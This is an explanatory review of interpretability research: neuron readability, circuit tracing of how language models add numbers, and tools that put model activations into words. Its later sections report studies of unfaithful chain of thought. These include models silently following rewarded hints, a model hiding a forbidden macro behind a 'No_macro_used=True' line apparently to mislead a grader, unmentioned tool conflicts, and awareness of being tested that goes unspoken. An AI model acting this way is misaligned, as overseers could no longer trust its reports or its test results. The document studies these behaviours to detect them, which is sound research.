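The middle row, reported by Hindustan Times, removes the difference between models. Most of the increase remains, so newer models can't explain most of it. But the tools had also improved since 2023, and the test had changed from predicting activations to judging whether a neuron has one main meaning. These figures don't show how much each change contributed.

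Counting poles also makes a network look tidier. In the example with cats, cars and poems, the first neuron is positive for cats and negative for both cars and poems. The second is positive for cars and negative for poems. Three of the four poles have exactly one meaning, yet the network stores three features in two neurons, which is superposition by definition. A high share of poles with one meaning therefore makes the poles easier to read, but it doesn't rule out superposition.

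Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on his threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He asks readers to treat the figures as a rough guide.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, replaced some of these judgments with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's neurons belong to groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

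They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats, it would have risen by 0.058, which means the model would have given the correct next token about 6% less probability. Inspectors could then concentrate on the strongest 7.8%. But the loss is an average, so switching off a weak activation that matters once in a thousand pages would hardly change it. The loss would rise by the same 0.058 if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the hundredth about 1/330 of its former probability.

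Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons make a neuron active and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, mainly responded to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

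For the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. Another language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This rules out descriptions that merely sound good, but random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentions only Colorado is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe, even if the neuron also responds to Utah. Choosing between passages about neighboring states would be a harder and more informative test.

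An accuracy of 95% can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose 100 passages out of 100,000 activate it, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. The judge would pick 95 passages that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activation at each token. They switched the neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put the predicted activations in its place. At high activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible prediction could have undone. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible prediction could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 5.8. This is the strongest of the tests, because the predicted activations have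 to replace the real ones inside the model. But it leaves out weak activations, and restoring one neuron doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, when their errors could add up.

The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions apply to text beyond the examples they came from. But a neuron may also respond to things other than what activates it most strongly.

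### More neurons in larger models

All the figures on weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, instead of fixing the number of neurons in advance.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. The number needed per token rose with model size in all four families of dense models (those without experts).

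| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the 286,000 neurons for a single token. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model by hand, though perhaps not for AI agents. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about meanings, because each neuron could still have one clear meaning. He expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and such models would plausibly need more neurons at a time.

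The study also makes the 7.8% look less representative. Tigges and colleagues did not alter one expert, which handles every token. If its neurons are counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss limit.

Routers may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. In the post, inneratom-ai doesn't test the 90% figure itself but plans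 to do so next.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work describes a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron outputs. In most language models, the layers add their results to a shared vector called the residual stream. Each neuron in these layers has one fixed output vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce.

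One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John": the tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, and an automatic description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

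Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

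This answers part of Nanda's complaint, because a neuron with many triggers can still have one effect. But "John" can refer to two unrelated people, so someone who knows only that the neuron is adding "John" has to look at other neurons to find out whether the model is dealing with passwords or scripture.

Practical tasks give a less subjective test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers did no additional training and chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on a few examples labeled by people. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that other researchers had deliberately hidden in models.

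### From parts to the whole

Olah raises a further problem in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Even if researchers can divide a very large model into pieces they understand, they still have to use those pieces to understand the whole model. Nanda makes the same objection to Cammarata with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly would have no warning of the plan. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

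Most of those pairs probably don't matter, and inspectors can check which ones do. The weights show which neurons feed into which, and ablation can test whether a connection has any effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for tracing such connections, and found that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as active features from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata expects understanding to build up as it does in a crossword, where each answer limits the possible answers around it. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about, such as deception, though he calls his broader hope for the field highly speculative.

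The clock arithmetic network suggests that the last step can still be difficult. Formulas describe 433 of its neurons better than anyone has described the neurons of a language model, but none of the formulas shows that the network does addition, which appears only in how the neurons combine.

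## How language models add two numbers

Researchers could describe the clock arithmetic network with formulas because it did only one task. A language model does thousands, but researchers can pick one simple skill and try to trace it. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 is a good choice because there are only 10,000 such sums, so researchers can run them all and see exactly when each part of the model is active. Three groups have traced this skill, and each describes it differently.

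### A readable substitute

Anthropic's method is called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like the clock arithmetic network. The researchers kept its attention layers and trained a substitute for its layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a neuron layer's output from that layer's input rather than to reconstruct activations. Each feature can also contribute to the output of later layers. Haiku's substitute has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

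The substitute makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for them at every layer. They also keep attention the same as in the original model. Features then affect one another only through multiplication and addition. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a third feature, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the third feature receives 0.4 in total.

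The researchers draw these contributions as arrows between features to make a graph from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least important features, typically nine in ten, which reduces the behavior the graph explains by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers reverse the sign of a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

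### Two paths to 95

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5".

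Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Although the estimate is off by 3, any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision that helps narrow down the result.

The features for pairs, which the researchers call lookup table features, are there for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when its total input is high enough. If that input comes directly from the two numbers, it has the form *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), where *u* depends only on the first number and *v* only on the second. Suppose such a feature tried to detect sums of 5. It would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but

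[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs a step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

The interventions support the division into paths. Suppressing the last digit of either number shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes did the opposite. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But with the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such details, and the first test alone might have led them to report a mechanism that doesn't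 exist.

The model also uses these features in text without a plus sign. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 is active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding.

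### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method it described.

Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because adding improved its predictions, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanations.

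Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9. But in the school method, the tens digit depends on whether there is a 1 to carry, while Haiku's estimate of 92 remained when the researchers disrupted the last digits. Because the explanation leads to the correct sum, a reader could not have noticed anything wrong with it.

This example shows that a model can give a sensible explanation of a correct answer without having used the method it describes. A person who asks a model for its reasons may therefore learn how people would solve the problem rather than how the model did. A single example doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods, and this one gives no reason to suspect deceit.

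### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied arithmetic in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems from all four basic operations, but only those the models got right.

To find the parts of a model that matter, the researchers first ran it on one problem, replaced one part's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then tested the selected parts of Llama3-8B by replacing all other activations with their averages. The model scored 0.96, where the full model scores 1. The score measures how highly the model still rates the correct answer, not the share of problems it solves. This test shows where the calculation happens but not how the model does it.

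They then examined single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. Many had simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it helps with 226 − 68 by slightly raising the scores of all the answers in that range.

A few such rules can determine the answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds a point to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds a point to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 tied at 2 points. Of these, only 158 gets a point from the third rule, so the correct answer has 3 points and no other number has more than 2.

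Nikankin and colleagues listed possible rules and counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped with the rule by more than 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule. A neuron can pass this threshold despite many exceptions, and people chose the rules after looking at the neurons, so the 91% alone is modest evidence.

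Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The drop was limited because several rules support each answer. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen using all the rules that apply to a problem, brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules did much less harm.

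Nikankin and colleagues also found that when Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than when it got a problem right. In some cases, this was because a neuron failed to respond to a problem that its rule covers. The errors can't be due to too few rules, because the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right.

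### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) first examines how a model represents a number. It covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right. In all three, the vectors for the numbers combine a straight line, which rises with the number, and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalized helix.

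Researchers have proposed that language models add two numbers by adding their angles on circles, as the clock arithmetic network does. Take 36 + 59. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. An error of only 3.6° on this circle would give 94 or 96, but the first circle rules those out because they don't end in 5.

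To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and then inserted activations for the correct one. The real activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Activations calculated from the helix, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so the result doesn't come simply from the formula's flexibility.

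They also traced the steps in GPT-J. A few attention heads move the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model still got 80% of the sums right when they kept 1% of the neurons and set the rest to their average activations. When they replaced the inputs of those neurons with sums of waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

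However, they could not find the operation that combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock network, but other methods, such as the Pizza algorithm, can also add angles. The helix also did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the vectors must contain something else that those tasks use.

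### Whether the accounts conflict

| Study | Models | What it describes | Method of addition | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | neurons | many narrow rules | 91% of key neurons match a rule (Llama3-8B) |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | vectors for numbers | adding angles on a helix | formulas keep about 75% of key neurons' performance (GPT-J) |
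| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | features of a substitute | parallel paths | not measured |

Each figure in the last column measures something different, so the column doesn't rank the studies. The first two studies seem to contradict each other about how models add. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one, even though both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

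Much of the conflict disappears because a neuron that takes its input from a helix can apply a rule of thumb and also be part of a calculation with angles. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (sum − 5)). This is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. If the neuron is active only when this input is above 0.9, it applies the rule "the sum ends in 5". A neuron whose input came from a larger circle would be active for a range of sums.

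Haiku's paths also fit this picture. The last-digit path has the same role as the circle that repeats every 10, and the rough estimate has the same role as the line and the largest circle. Ameisen and colleagues consider their account complementary to the one with angles. Their lookup table features may be the kind of step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, though nobody has shown this in the same model.

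Some differences remain between the three accounts. Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95 followed by any digit, and waves describe these poorly. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum mattered less than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may combine adding angles with other methods. A good test would be to use the helix to predict when each rule-following neuron in GPT-J should be active, then check whether those predictions reproduce the results of removing the neurons. For now, the three accounts seem to describe mostly the same calculation at different levels, though the rules seem to capture a part that the other two miss.

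### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these examples show only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is that the substitute model does not fully match the original. Haiku's substitute had an error of 21.7% in reproducing the outputs of the layers of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute without corrections for a smaller research model with 18 layers, leaving out the prompts that were easiest to predict. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the remaining prompts. Adding corrections makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, the graph for the disguised words consisted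 almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes where to direct its attention. For example, Haiku correctly chose B, for 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph shows that features on option B led to this answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. The graphs also don't normally show features that are inactive because something suppressed them, even when the answer depends on those features being inactive.

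Labels are another source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled addition features from ordinary text, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. They found such mistakes by checking the features on all 10,000 sums. No complete list of inputs exists for topics such as harmful requests, so wrong labels there are much harder to catch.

Some of these problems have become easier to work on. Anthropic opened its tools to outside researchers, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for the method. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced neurons without using the substitute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,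 2026) also surveys attempts to train models with sparse weights or sparse attention, so that there are fewer connections to trace. It still warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. All the models in these three studies of addition date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

### Whether rules of thumb count as reasoning

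Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by memorizing answers, and concluded that they use a collection of rules, which falls between the two. The argument against calling this reasoning is that such rules don't work far beyond the problems the model learned them from. Haiku's method, for example, needs an estimate within 5 of the sum. That is a margin of 5% for a sum near 100 but 0.0005% for a sum near a million, so the model would need either an extremely accurate estimate or extra paths for the digits in between. The method taught in school works for numbers of any length with only a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

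The school method also relies on memorized facts. A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper has to remember that 6 + 9 is 15, so a model should be judged by how its parts work together, not by whether it uses a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues call what they found a "Graph of Heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones instead of all contributing to the answer at once. Haiku can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. When it works out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed into features that lead to 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model continue the calculation.

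The case for reasoning seems stronger for sums that the models get right. The models compute partial results that depend correctly on the numbers, and changing those results changes the answer. Memorized answers alone would not let a model use the same features to date an issue of *Polymer*. But this is reasoning about numbers of a familiar size, and none of the three studies found a procedure that would work for numbers of any length. The two studies of open models used only numbers that fit in a single token. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into single digits and have to combine them, so they may have learned something closer to carrying.

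## Reading what a language model does not write down

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work for every prompt. Reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, is much quicker and requires no access to weights or activations. But the chain of thought helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its false account of carrying the 1 after it had answered, so that example does not show whether working written before an answer is more reliable.

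### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models write down what influences their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

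The researchers also trained a model in six artificial settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow these hints on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

When a model's written reasoning omits a hint it used, the rest of that reasoning may still be true. A model can also use a hint without writing anything down, so these tests reveal little about problems that are too long to solve without writing out steps.

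*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar case in Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model. A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that gives 0.2 points for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The model always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gives an even number, such as 42, and never mentions the reward. The effect depends on small details of the prompt and does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

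Even correct reasoning may not determine a model's answer. On one problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in its chain of thought and then wrote 48 as its answer.

### Putting an activation into words

Researchers with access to a model's activations do not have to rely on what it writes. At each layer, the model produces a long list of activations for each token. A natural language autoencoder turns one of these lists into a paragraph of ordinary text.

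The method uses two additional copies of the model. The verbalizer receives a state in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the state's numbers from the description alone. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the reconstructor to rebuild states from them.

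Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the average state).

If guessing the average state gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt states have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody labels the states with what the model is thinking, so this is unsupervised learning. The method works much like a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of a dictionary of features. At first the verbalizer can't read states and produces nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. To get these summaries, they showed Opus the beginning of a text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point.

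These summaries are guesses based on the text, because Opus 4.5 never saw the states. They also influence the style of the later descriptions, so a description may read like a train of thought partly because the verbalizer learned from examples written that way.

### Why accurate rebuilding does not make a description true

The two copies could invent a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "blue teapot" for every state about Russian speakers, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase meant and rebuild those states accurately. Something like this happened in early experiments that skipped the summaries, where some runs eventually produced garbled text even as their rebuilding scores rose.

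Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the later versions for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description can also contain false details that do little harm to the reconstruction. One description of a passage about Korean history claimed that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the passage never mentioned. The description still had the right theme, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

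The third problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model and can add its own inferences. If a state contains traces of vodka and bad weather, the verbalizer might add Russia even if the original model had not connected them to it. A sparse autoencoder does much simpler arithmetic on the state, so it is less able to add such inferences.

To measure errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each description's claims about the text and check them against it. They found false claims at "a substantial rate", which stayed about the same during training even as the rebuilding improved. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once.

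Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and put little weight on single details. This is sensible, but they tested the approach only on claims about the text. They could not directly check claims about the model's plans, and a wrong guess about a plan could also recur at many tokens.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method to investigate odd behavior in Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian.

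Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and hardly ever named any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated some prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They then searched the data and found such examples. This strongly supports the reading, because the reading led to a prediction about something outside the model that could easily have been wrong.

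In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. Circuit tracing supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and this earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

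The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The timing fits their interpretation, though it is weaker evidence than the tracing of the number.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one state from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's real state. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house".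 However, the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy or incoherent.

The edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers avoided this problem in the experiment with odd and even numbers by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Neither word is a possible answer, yet the model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the state, so the descriptions must capture something about the reward that affects the model's choice.

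A case from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, is less convincing. The model had been told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. That may be correct, but anyone who saw the script would suspect the same thing, so the verbalizer might have inferred it from the script alone.

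### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognizes them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states showed awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

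To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to a test. This makes false alarms a serious concern. If each description had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%.

The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer in them. But a benchmark problem looks more like a test than a conversation does, so the verbalizer may be more likely to guess that it is one. In one description that counted as awareness, the verbalizer wrote that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. This could mean that the model was treating the task as a test, or only that the task resembled one.

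Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changes when it should. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were within the noise. They also took a direction associated with being tested and added it to the model's states, which raised the measure, or subtracted it, which lowered the measure.

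These checks show that the descriptions respond to information in the states about testing. The researchers acknowledge that 26% still cannot be read as the probability that the model believes it is being tested. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure found less awareness of testing than the model had stated in writing, because the sample of 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned it. The checks also do not show whether the information changes what the model does.

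### The words a state makes likely

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used on the outputs of single neurons, produces a list of words rather than sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, introduces it as a way to find the words a model could produce about its state, whether or not it is about to produce them.

The method measures how a small change to a state would change the model's output at the same token and all later ones. The researchers calculated these effects for 1,000 texts and averaged them. The averages form a table *J* for each layer, called a Jacobian after the mathematical name for a table of slopes. Another table, *W*, is part of the model and converts its final state into scores for words. The lens combines them:

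word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × state),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step.

Suppose a state has only two numbers. In three texts, raising the first by one unit would raise the score for "spider" by 3, 0 and 0 points, an average of 1. If the average effect of the second number is 0.5, the state (2, 1) gives "spider" a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, leaving out the rescaling. If the average effects on "ant" are −0.2 and 1, "ant" scores 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 1 = 0.6, so "spider" ranks higher.

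Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one unusual prompt. Because the lens relies on this average, its reading can be wrong when the model uses a state in an unusual way. Neither the lens nor the autoencoder needs labels for the model's internal states, so both depend on regularities across many examples.

The lens can show the steps of a calculation that the model does not write out. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the middle layers, 21 reaches the top of the list first. Then 42 reaches it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last few layers. This is the order in which the calculation has to happen. The researchers also replaced activations at different depths and found that the same layers mattered for the answer.

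### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Anthropic team tested such steps by changing them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. It answers 8 without writing "spider", but the word appears in the lens's list in the middle layers.

Each word in the lens has a direction in the space of possible states. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every token and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would now have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

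The model seems to use the intermediate idea before it has worked out the answer. In tests on many such questions, swapping the intermediate idea took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If swapping the animals had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", it would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

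On 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another experiment tested whether one swap could change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

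Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them. The second explanation would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that other models represent numbers as a helix, which a single direction per number may describe poorly.

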